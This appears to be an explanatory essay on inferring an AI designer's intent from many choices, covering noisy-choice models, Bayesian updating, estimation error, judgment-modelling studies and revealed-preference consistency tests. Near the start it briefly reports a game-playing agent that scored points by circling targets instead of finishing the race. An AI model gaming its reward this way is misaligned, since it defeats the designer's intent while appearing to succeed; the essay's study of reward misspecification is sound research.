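# Inferring a designer's stable intent from many of their decisions

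## What designer intent is and how choices give evidence of it

People who build or train an AI system make many decisions about it, such as writing scoring rules, recording examples of the behaviour they want, rating outputs, correcting errors and sometimes switching the system off. Designer intent is the aim behind those decisions, meaning what the person or group in charge wants the system to bring about. Each decision is imperfect evidence of that aim, since designers overlook things, run out of time and make mistakes. Does the pattern across many decisions show the intent better than one decision does, and if so, under what conditions?

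*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A designer has preferences between outcomes. A reward function gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and the true reward function is the one that matches the designer's preferences. Nobody has written it down, so the system pursues a proxy reward function, which the designer writes by hand or a program fits to the designer's ratings. The environment is the situation in which the system acts, and it determines how likely each outcome is for each way of behaving. For example, the proxy reward for a coding agent that maintains a company's software might count the automated tests that the code passes. The company wants software that works, and the count only approximates that.

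Economists have long inferred that a person who picks one option when another was available prefers the one they picked. They call this a revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds the same assumption in much of machine learning. It is most explicit in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward.

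### Why designers do not simply write the intent down

OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system scored highly by circling around a few targets and never finished the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such gaps between the reward and what the designer intended are normal, and compares them with gaps in contracts. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but the parties probably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

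Reward functions have such gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, and they may reasonably decide that thinking of more isn't worth the effort. Some of what they want can't be expressed in a form that known learning methods can use. They also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

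A choice can also reveal only a limited amount about a designer's intent. Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy reward resulting from a designer's k-bit message cannot contain more than k bits of information about the true reward. A choice among four known options carries at most two bits, so one such choice cannot convey a complicated aim, however carefully the designer makes it.

This suggests treating a written reward function as one more piece of evidence about the designer's intent, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this idea by treating most of what designers do as choosing, from a set of options, roughly the one that best serves the intended reward. A rater who compares two outputs chooses between them. A demonstrator, who performs a task so that the system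 can learn from it, chooses among all the ways they could have performed it. Someone who presses the off switch chooses stopping over whatever the system was about to do. However, an observer often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference about the intent.

### One traveller, three bookings

Suppose a traveller can fly for $1 in 9 hours, $2 in 5 hours, $6 in 2 hours or $9 in 1 hour. She wants to minimise the price plus w dollars for every hour of travel, where w is the value she puts on an hour. An observer knows all of this except w.

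She books ($2, 5 h). She pays one dollar more than she would for ($1, 9 h) and saves four hours, so w is at least 0.25. She also turns down ($6, 2 h), which would save three more hours for four more dollars, so w is at most 1.33. Turning down ($9, 1 h) doesn't narrow the range, since it only requires w to be below 1.75. Every value between 0.25 and 1.33 fits her booking equally well. These values make up the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions compatible with the choices so far.

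On another day the choice is between ($4, 3 h) and ($2, 5 h), and she takes the more expensive flight. She pays two dollars more to save two hours, so w is at least 1. Together, the two bookings narrow the range to between 1 and 1.33, less than a third of its former width.

On a third day, she takes ($1, 9 h) over ($2, 5 h). This implies that w is below 0.25, so no value of w fits all her choices. An observer who assumes she always picks the best option must conclude that she has no stable aim of this form. Formal consistency tests look for such conflicts, but real people produce so many that a method failing at the first one would be of little use.

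### Allowing for noise

The usual remedy is to assume that people tend to pick better options without always doing so. In the noisy-choice model, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × value of c), which gives:

P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all options)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random. In the limit of infinite β, they always pick the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint like those in the flight example. The model is called Boltzmann rationality, the logit model or, for choices between two options, the Bradley-Terry model. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, it satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

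The model predicts mistakes mainly when options are close in value. For the traveller, a flight's value is the negative of its total cost. If w is 0.7 and β is 1, she picks ($2, 5 h) from the original four flights 75% of the time, ($1, 9 h) 12%, ($6, 2 h) 11% and ($9, 1 h) 1%.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a conclusion about w. The observer starts with a degree of belief in each value of w, and multiplies it by the probability that someone with that w would have made the choice she made. After rescaling so that the beliefs sum to one, this is the new belief:

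P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The observer starts from this new belief when interpreting the next choice. If w has only three possible values, all equally likely at first, and β is 1, the observer's beliefs change as follows.

| Choices so far | w = 0.2 | w = 0.7 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($2, 5 h) from the four flights | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| then ($4, 3 h) over ($2, 5 h) | 11% | 40% | 49% |
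| then ($1, 9 h) over ($2, 5 h) | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| then ($2, 5 h) from the four flights, three more times | 17% | 77% | 6% |

The third booking nearly rules out 1.2, because someone who valued an hour at $1.20 would accept four extra hours to save a dollar only about 2% of the time. The middle value, 0.7, strictly contradicts two of her first three bookings, but neither would be very surprising if it were correct. After three additional ordinary bookings, 0.7 is much better supported than the other values.

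The answer depends on β. With β at 3, the first three bookings would put about three quarters of the belief on 0.2. Someone has to choose or estimate β, and according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning from human feedback still use one fixed number for people's overall noisiness.

Researchers have run a larger version of this exercise. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced a flight-booking game in which an assistant learns a user's preferences over repeated rounds. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simplified the game so that the assistant learns only from the user's choices. In each of five rounds, a simulated user picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price.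 There are 624 possible sets of preferences. An ideal learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly gets better at predicting new choices with each round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports its final accuracy as 81%, compared with 33% for guessing. The off-the-shelf language models in the study, which date from 2024 and 2025, often stopped improving after one round. Later choices therefore add information to the first, but a learner has to combine the choices properly to benefit.

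Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to rate how much they cared about each feature, then choose flights that fit those ratings, taking at least 30 seconds to think about each choice. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. That is a lot of inconsistency for such a simple task, although some of it may come from the questionnaire, since a five-point scale for each feature only crudely describes what someone wants from a flight.

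Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, replaced some of the simulated user's five choices with random ones. When one choice was random, the ideal learner's beliefs mostly recovered by the last round, but when three were random, the learner remained uncertain.

### What there are many of

"Many choices" could mean that the same person faces the same situation repeatedly. If the traveller never errs, her second booking from the same pair of flights adds nothing to her first. If she errs at random, repetition does help, because it reveals how often she errs. Suppose she takes ($2, 5 h) over ($1, 9 h) 86% of the time. This frequency fits w = 0.7 with β = 1, but it fits w = 0.4 with β = 3 and w = 1.15 with β = 0.5 equally well, because it depends only on β × (4w − 1). No number of further bookings from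 the same pair would distinguish between these combinations.

A different situation distinguishes the three candidates. When she chooses between ($4, 3 h) and ($2, 5 h), they predict that she takes the faster flight 35%, 3% and 54% of the time, respectively.

Some choices give much more evidence of intent than others. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can reach a goal by crossing a rug or going around it. If a person prefers the path around the rug, this rules out the half of the possible reward functions under which crossing the rug is good. It gives no evidence about the goal, because both paths reach it. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues note that a choice between flights that differ in exactly one feature is direct evidence about that feature. When they chose option sets to be informative, the ideal learner became almost perfect within five rounds.

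The choices may also come from different people, as they do whenever a team builds a system. This helps because the others may not share one person's blind spots. But the choices are evidence of a single intent only if the people share one. If one person values an hour at $0.20 and another values it at $1.20, the best fit to their pooled bookings will probably fall somewhere in between and describe neither of them.

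### Why choices disagree

The noisy-choice model treated the traveller's third booking as a slip. Slips are random errors with no consistent direction, so their effect shrinks when an observer averages over many choices.

But perhaps she booked on a website that shows prices in large type and hides the flight times. She would then lean towards cheap flights every time, and this systematic error would leave the observer confident in a wrong value of w after a thousand bookings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list well-documented systematic errors, including loss aversion and the effect of how a question is framed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes one in robotics, where people demonstrating a task attend to some features and neglect others, but standard IRL pools all their demonstrations as equally informative.

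Or perhaps she retired between the second booking and the third, and now has time to spare. In that case none of her choices was a mistake. Her aim changed, which is drift, and the observer should give the older bookings less weight. The standard calculation can't detect drift because it assumes w is fixed, so Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the choices come in.

Three bookings cannot show which explanation is right. A longer record helps distinguish some of them, since slips should scatter in both directions and drift should line up with the dates. Systematic error is harder to identify, because consistently erring towards cheap flights looks exactly like preferring them.

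### Whether there is a number to find

Everything so far assumes that w exists and that the traveller's choices reflect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to modelling people's values this way. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when a choice comes up, and these preferences can depend on context and change over time. Some values may have no common scale. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom, may neither prefer one option nor find them equal. Fitting a model to that person's decision would produce a trade-off that they never made. A preference also ranks options without giving the reasons for the ranking, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

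This seems right as a description of people, but how much it matters here depends on the designer's aim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for learning reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Trading price against hours is a clear case, and the designer of a flight-booking tool probably does have something like w in mind. A team that wants a general assistant to be both honest and kind may not have decided how to trade one off against the other until a hard case forces it to. The team's early decisions then partly determine its intent, so an observer would be wrong to treat them as noisy measurements of something already fixed.

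## How many decisions it takes to average out random error

If a designer has a stable aim and their choices differ from it only by random error, observing more decisions gives a better estimate of the aim, and we can calculate how much better with simple probability.

If the designer chooses correctly between two options 70% of the time, and each error is independent of the others, the majority of five such choices is right about 84% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong. The majority of 25 choices is right about 98% of the time.

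The gain from more choices depends heavily on how far the designer's accuracy is above chance. If they are right 55% of the time, the majority of 25 choices is right only 69% of the time, and it takes more than 400 choices to reach 98%. If they are right 45% of the time, adding choices makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of 25 is right only about 31% of the time.

### The error in an estimated weight

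A majority only settles which of two options is better. Usually an observer wants a quantity, such as w, the number of dollars that the flight-booking traveller puts on an hour. Suppose she chooses between a slow flight and one that costs d dollars more and saves h hours. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability that she takes the faster flight is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(wh − d)))

Let y be 1 if she takes the faster flight and 0 if she doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of her actual choice changes with w at the rate (y − p)βh. The average square of this rate is called the Fisher information, and it measures how much one choice reveals about w. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), one choice carries:

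information about w = β²h² × p(1 − p)

The information from independent choices adds up. With many choices, the standard error of the best estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is one over the square root of the total:

standard error of w ≈ 1 / (βh × √(n × p(1 − p)))

The error therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many choices. Suppose w is 0.7, β is 1, and the faster flight saves two hours for $1.40, which makes the two flights equally good for her. The standard error is then about 20 cents after 25 choices, 10 cents after 100 and 5 cents after 400.

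### Close calls and obvious ones

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the traveller is equally likely to take either flight. If the faster flight cost $6 more for the same two hours, she would take it only about 1% of the time. An observer would need about 25 choices like this to learn as much about w as from one choice where she was equally likely to take either flight.

The size of the difference between the options matters too, because the information grows with h². A balanced choice that saves four hours for $2.80 carries four times as much information as one that saves two hours for $1.40. So the most useful choices are close calls between very different options. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that people choose between very different options as reliably as between similar ones, which may be optimistic.

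However, a choice between two exactly balanced flights gives no information about β, because she picks each half the time whether she is careful or careless. The information a choice gives about β is p(1 − p) × (wh − d)², which peaks when she picks the better flight about 92% of the time. A good record therefore includes both close choices, which show her trade-off, and some fairly easy ones, which show how reliable she is. Very obvious choices add little information about either.

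No mixture of choices can separate β from the overall scale of the reward. Suppose the value of a flight is −(a × price + b × hours), with both weights unknown. The choice probabilities depend only on βa and βb, so doubling both weights and halving β leaves them unchanged. Varied choices can determine the ratio b/a, which is w, but they can't distinguish a designer with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The flight example avoids this problem only because it fixes the weight on price at one.

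For a single designer, the ambiguity in scale is mostly harmless, since doubling a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone adds two designers' rewards or weighs a reward against a penalty with its own units.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about close calls without assuming noisy choices. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c for failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so an observer can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

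If the test results always settled the diagnosis, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover c to a useful precision, even from unlimited decisions. When the cases are uncertain, an observer can get within ε of c with probability 1 − δ from this many decisions:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740 decisions. No method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

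In this setting, halving the error takes twice as many decisions, because each decision by a doctor who never slips rules out a range of values for c. If the doctor ignores some of the test results and the observer doesn't know which, the number of decisions needed grows faster, roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε. The observer can still recover c exactly in the limit of infinitely many decisions, under some technical conditions.

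The result's main weakness is probably its assumption that the observer knows how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack, and that an ideal doctor judges this correctly. A doctor who overestimates this likelihood would treat the same patients as one who judges it correctly but worries more about missing a heart attack.

### When errors are shared

The calculations so far hold only if errors are independent, but a designer's errors are often related. For example, someone who misunderstands a rating guideline may make the same mistake on everything they rate that afternoon.

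Suppose each choice yields an estimate whose error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of n errors has variance nσ² from the individual errors, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More choices shrink the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2σ², the same variance that five independent choices would give.

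| Number of choices | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.36σ² | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.04σ² | 0.23σ² | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.21σ² | 4.8 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.20σ² | 5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

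The correlation between one person's errors can be much higher than 0.2. A Dutch casino chain ran three competitions in which visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large container, and many guessed repeatedly. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used almost 1.2 million of these guesses to compare averaging one person's guesses with averaging different people's.

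People's persistent tendencies to guess high or low varied about twice as much as the noise from one guess to the next. In the formula above, that makes ρ about two thirds, so unlimited guesses from one person are worth only about 1.5 guesses from different people. Direct estimates of that number were between 1.46 and 1.57, after adjusting for improvement with practice.

The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, but about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. By the same formula, this raises the limit from about 1.25 independent guesses to 2. People chose their own timing, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. The figures also may not apply to designers, because guessing a number of objects is quite unlike expressing a preference. Still, twenty ratings from one sitting probably average out less error than twenty spread over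 a month, if the designer's aim stays the same.

Even pooling everyone's guesses didn't always work. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high. An error like this is a bias, meaning a gap between the average estimate and the truth. It enters the total error separately from the variance:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

An estimate's error is the difference between the estimate and the average estimate, plus the difference between the average estimate and the truth. When we square this sum and average the result, the cross term is zero because the differences from the average estimate average to zero.

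Suppose a booking website makes the traveller's w look 30 cents too low, and a single choice gives a variance of 1, as in the balanced example above. The mean squared error after n choices is then 0.09 + 1/n. From the twelfth choice on, the bias contributes more than the noise. Going from 100 choices to 1,000 reduces the typical error only from 32 cents to 30.

A persistent tendency can count as bias or as correlation between errors, depending on whether the observer is studying one traveller or many. If the observer wants to estimate this traveller's w, her website's influence is a bias. If the observer averages over many travellers on different websites, that influence is an error shared by all of her choices, and it may partly cancel against other travellers' errors.

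### Models that outperform the person they imitate

By the 1960s, psychologists were testing whether the pattern in a person's decisions is more accurate than the decisions themselves. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the test's 11 scores that best reproduced their ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to choose the weights.

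The models nevertheless predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists, and 25 of the 29 models beat the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg built each model from only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the model beat the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

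Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 prediction tasks. They used a formula known as the lens model equation, which divides a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. Re measures how well a weighted sum of the available information predicts the outcomes, and Rs measures how well another such sum reproduces the judge's predictions. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. C reflects any useful knowledge the judge has that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

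Replacing the judge with a model of the judge removes the inconsistency, which sets Rs to 1, but also removes the judge's extra knowledge. The model's accuracy is therefore G × Re. It beats the judge if inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy more than the extra knowledge raises it.

Across the 259 tasks, the models were usually more accurate than the judges, with an average accuracy of 0.64 compared with 0.55. The average Rs was 0.80, while C averaged only 0.05. The 0.64 probably overstates the models' accuracy, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the formula and did not test the models on new cases. Goldberg's models gained only 0.02 or 0.03 on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller for experienced judges and for judges who had to find or assess the relevant information themselves.

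Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and modelling them did not improve on this. This makes sense if the models work by removing random inconsistency, since averaging across 29 people had already removed most of it.

### Whether the models recovered the judges' policies

Goldberg, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others interpreted the results to mean that each judge had a sound policy but applied it unreliably, and that a model could recover the policy from the judge's record. If they were right, this would support the idea that a designer's intent can be inferred from their decisions.

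Dawes later found a problem with this reading. If a model succeeds because it has recovered the judge's weights, those weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), he compared them with random weights and equal weights in five studies. The random weights had the right signs, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour, for example, but their sizes were arbitrary. These are the average correlations with the true outcomes:

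| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

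Random weights did about as well as the judges' own on average, and equal weights did better in every study. The judges' weights clearly beat random ones only in the ellipse task, where the judges learned the right answer after each trial.

Yu and Kuncel (2020) ran a more recent test in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, using data on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities and then made an overall judgment. Yu and Kuncel ran 10,000 simulations for each of three samples, each time applying one set of random positive weights to every candidate's ratings. The weighted ratings predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall judgments in 77%, 100% and 100% of the simulations.

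Yu and Kuncel then drew new random weights for each candidate, so the weights were no longer consistent. Accuracy fell by about half. In two of the three samples, the average result was about as good as the experts' judgments (correlations of 0.16 and 0.12, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 for the experts).

The evidence is strong that removing inconsistency improves predictions, but much weaker that the models recovered any particular judge's policy. The judges did contribute by choosing which information to consider and knowing whether each piece should raise or lower the prediction. But accurate predictions can't show that the sizes of the weights are right, because very different weights often give similar predictions. For example, Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

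How much harm it does to get the weights wrong depends on the options. Dawes notes that the exact weights seem to have little effect on the predictions as long as the features aren't negatively correlated. But if the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is exactly zero. Many design choices involve negatively correlated features, since designers usually have to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. For example, the traveller's faster flights cost more, so an observer who gets w wrong will often recommend the wrong flight.

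Fitting weights also takes a fair number of decisions. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per feature before they beat equal weights on new cases. Those figures come from predicting outcomes, so they are only a rough guide to fitting someone's preferences. Still, an observer with 30 decisions and ten features should probably be suspicious of precise weights.

### Predicting a person's own later choices

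A more direct test is whether a person's past choices predict their next ones. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran this test with an AI system and also compared choices with written instructions.

Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote a prompt describing their preferences for an AI agent, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar pairs of lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, either from the 13 earlier ones or from the prompt. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because the AI's decisions could determine their bonus. They didn't know that their later choices would be the test. Ellis and Huang had 267 participants after excluding people who wrote uninformative prompts or pasted in text.

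| Information given to the AI | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| An AI-written description of the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Most of the AI's success came from knowing what people generally choose, as the 65% in the first row shows. A person's own record added nine percentage points, and the prompt added six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, with the same kind of noisy choice as in the flight example, was right 75% of the time when fitted to each person's 13 choices, which is about as often as the AI.

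Ellis and Huang varied how many choices the AI saw and how difficult they were. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout, raised accuracy from 65% to only 68%. Two harder choices matched the accuracy of the written prompt, as did two from a set designed to expose inconsistencies in attitudes to risk. More choices of each kind helped, but by less and less. This is roughly what the calculations above suggest, because early choices remove the most uncertainty and obvious ones remove little.

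Two choices are as good as a prompt partly because the participants' prompts were so uninformative. Descriptions written by an AI with the same information and instructions closed most of the gap. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. A written description can therefore convey what the choices do, but people find it hard to write one. The quality of the description also matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its own descriptions did no better than the participants' prompts, but it reached 74% with Claude's.

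Individual results varied a lot. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants had to pick one of the two to guide an AI, 56% of those without a tie picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly different from guessing.

The earlier choices contain something stable and specific to the person, since predictions based on them agree with later choices more often than the 65% baseline. But agreement is an imperfect measure of how well the AI knows what the person wants. If someone picks the option they prefer only 80% of the time, an AI that knew their preferences perfectly would agree with them only 80% of the time. Without knowing how consistent the participants were, it is hard to say how close 74% is to the best possible result.

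An AI's agreement score also goes up when it correctly predicts people's mistakes. Some of the lottery pairs tested for reversals that contradict the standard theory of choice under risk, such as preferring the safer of two lotteries but switching to the riskier one when the chance of winning each falls by the same factor. The more reversals a participant showed, the harder they were to predict, but accuracy fell less when the AI saw their choices than when it saw their prompt. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are hard to put into words. If the reversals are mistakes, though, choices may have an advantage partly because they help the AI predict errors that the person wouldn't want it to copy.

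The new lotteries were deliberately similar to the old ones, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In the flight example, an AI that learned from bookings on a website that hid flight times would predict further bookings on that website very well. A better test of whether it had learned the traveller's intent would be to show her the times clearly and see whether its predictions still held.

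## Testing whether a record of choices fits one aim

The calculations so far assumed that the observer knew the form of the traveller's aim and only had to find w. An observer who doesn't know the form can first ask whether any stable preference could have produced the choices. Economists have an exact test for this.

The test applies to someone who repeatedly spends a budget on a bundle of goods while prices change. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she directly reveals a preference for A over B. If she also reveals a preference for B over C, she indirectly reveals a preference for A over C.

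Let x_t be the bundle she buys on occasion t, let p_t be the prices on that occasion, and let p_t·x be what bundle x costs at those prices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), as Andrews (2026) sets it out in *Revealed Rationality*, is the following condition:

if she reveals a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s

The bundle x_t can't have been strictly cheaper than x_s when she bought x_s. If it had been, she could have afforded x_t plus a little more of something. She would have preferred that to x_t, which she likes at least as much as x_s, so buying x_s would have been a mistake.

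Suppose apples cost $2 and bread rolls cost $1, and the shopper buys two apples and one roll. The next week, apples cost $1 and rolls cost $2, and she buys one apple and two rolls.

| Prices (apple, roll) | Cost of 2 apples, 1 roll | Cost of 1 apple, 2 rolls | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | $5 | $4 | 2 apples, 1 roll |
| $1, $2 | $4 | $5 | 1 apple, 2 rolls |

Each time she spends $5 when the other bundle would have cost $4. Her first purchase reveals a preference for two apples and one roll, and her second reveals the opposite preference. Indifference can't explain this, because both times the other bundle would have left her a dollar to buy more. So her choices violate GARP, and no stable preference under which more is better fits both.

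### Afriat's theorem

A person with a stable preference of this kind will always satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is a utility function (a rule that scores every bundle) for which every purchase was the best the person could afford. So if the purchases pass GARP, no other test of the same data can rule out that the person has some stable preference.

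The theorem also gives a way to build the function. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of occasions s and t:

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × p_t·(x_s − x_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her then. The other bundle was a dollar cheaper both times, so the inequalities become u_2 − u_1 ≤ −λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

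When suitable numbers exist, we can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of u_t + λ_t × p_t·(x − x_t) across all occasions t. On each occasion, this function gives the bundle she bought exactly u_t and every affordable bundle at most u_t.

The resulting function is only one of many that fit. Suppose the shopper had bought one apple and three rolls when apples cost $2 and rolls $1, and three apples and one roll when the prices were reversed. Each time, she spent $5 and the other bundle would have cost $7. Neither purchase shows how she ranks the two bundles, because each time she could not afford the other one. Her record passes the test, but it fits a preference for the first bundle just as well as a preference for the second.

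### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

One slip can violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are, most commonly with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, they multiply every budget by a factor e, so that a purchase reveals a preference for x_t over x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no violation remains.

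The shopper's reduced budget, e × $5, is more than $4 whenever e is above 0.8, so both revealed preferences still hold and conflict. At 0.8, each rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither is strictly cheaper and the violation disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8. Economists often take this to mean that she wastes up to a fifth of her budget, although Andrews cites objections to common interpretations of the index.

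Houtman and Maks proposed another measure, the size of the largest set of choices that satisfies GARP. To satisfy GARP, the shopper has to discard one of her two purchases. The money-pump index measures what a trader could gain from her inconsistency. The trader buys each bundle at the prices where it costs $4 and sells it to her at the prices where she pays $5, making $2 from the $10 she spends.

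With a longer record, the measures can rank designers differently. A single bad choice can give one designer a low CCEI, while another with many small violations scores much higher. Counting discarded choices, however, treats a trivial violation like a severe one. The count is probably more informative for a designer who occasionally clicks the wrong button, since a few misclicks hardly change it. The CCEI is better suited to a designer who is always slightly careless.

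The CCEI can also miss a violation when a rejected bundle costs exactly the budget. Suppose the shopper buys two apples and one roll at the first prices, then one apple and three rolls at the second. On the first occasion, the second bundle would also have cost $5, her whole budget. On the second occasion, she spends $7 when the first bundle would have cost $4. This violates GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the violation, so her CCEI is 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability one, provided each choice depends only on the current budget and uses all of it. The money-pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

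### Whether random choices would pass too

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. A shopper can violate GARP only when her budget lines cross. If prices stay the same and only her budget changes, she can't violate it whatever she buys, because she can never afford with the smaller budget what she bought with the larger one.

Even then, violations may be unlikely. Suppose someone picks a random point on each of the two $5 budget lines in the first example, and can buy fractions of an apple or a roll. A third of each line lies within the other budget, and a violation occurs only if both points fall in those parts. This happens one time in nine, so a person choosing at random would pass 89% of the time. A useful test needs many budgets that cross in many places. Economists check how demanding a test is by simulating random choices and measuring how often they fail.

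Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) designed the large experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* with this in mind. They recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, and the computer then picked one account with equal probability to pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed at random from round to round. At the end, each participant received the payment from one randomly chosen round, at €0.25 a point.

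Choi and colleagues found that only 22.8% of participants never violated GARP. Another 22.4% had some violations but still scored above 0.95 on the CCEI, a threshold that economists sometimes use for near-consistency. The average CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. Every simulated person violated GARP at least once, so the test was hard to pass by luck. Most participants' choices were clearly purposeful, but requiring perfect consistency would have ruled out more than three quarters of all participants.

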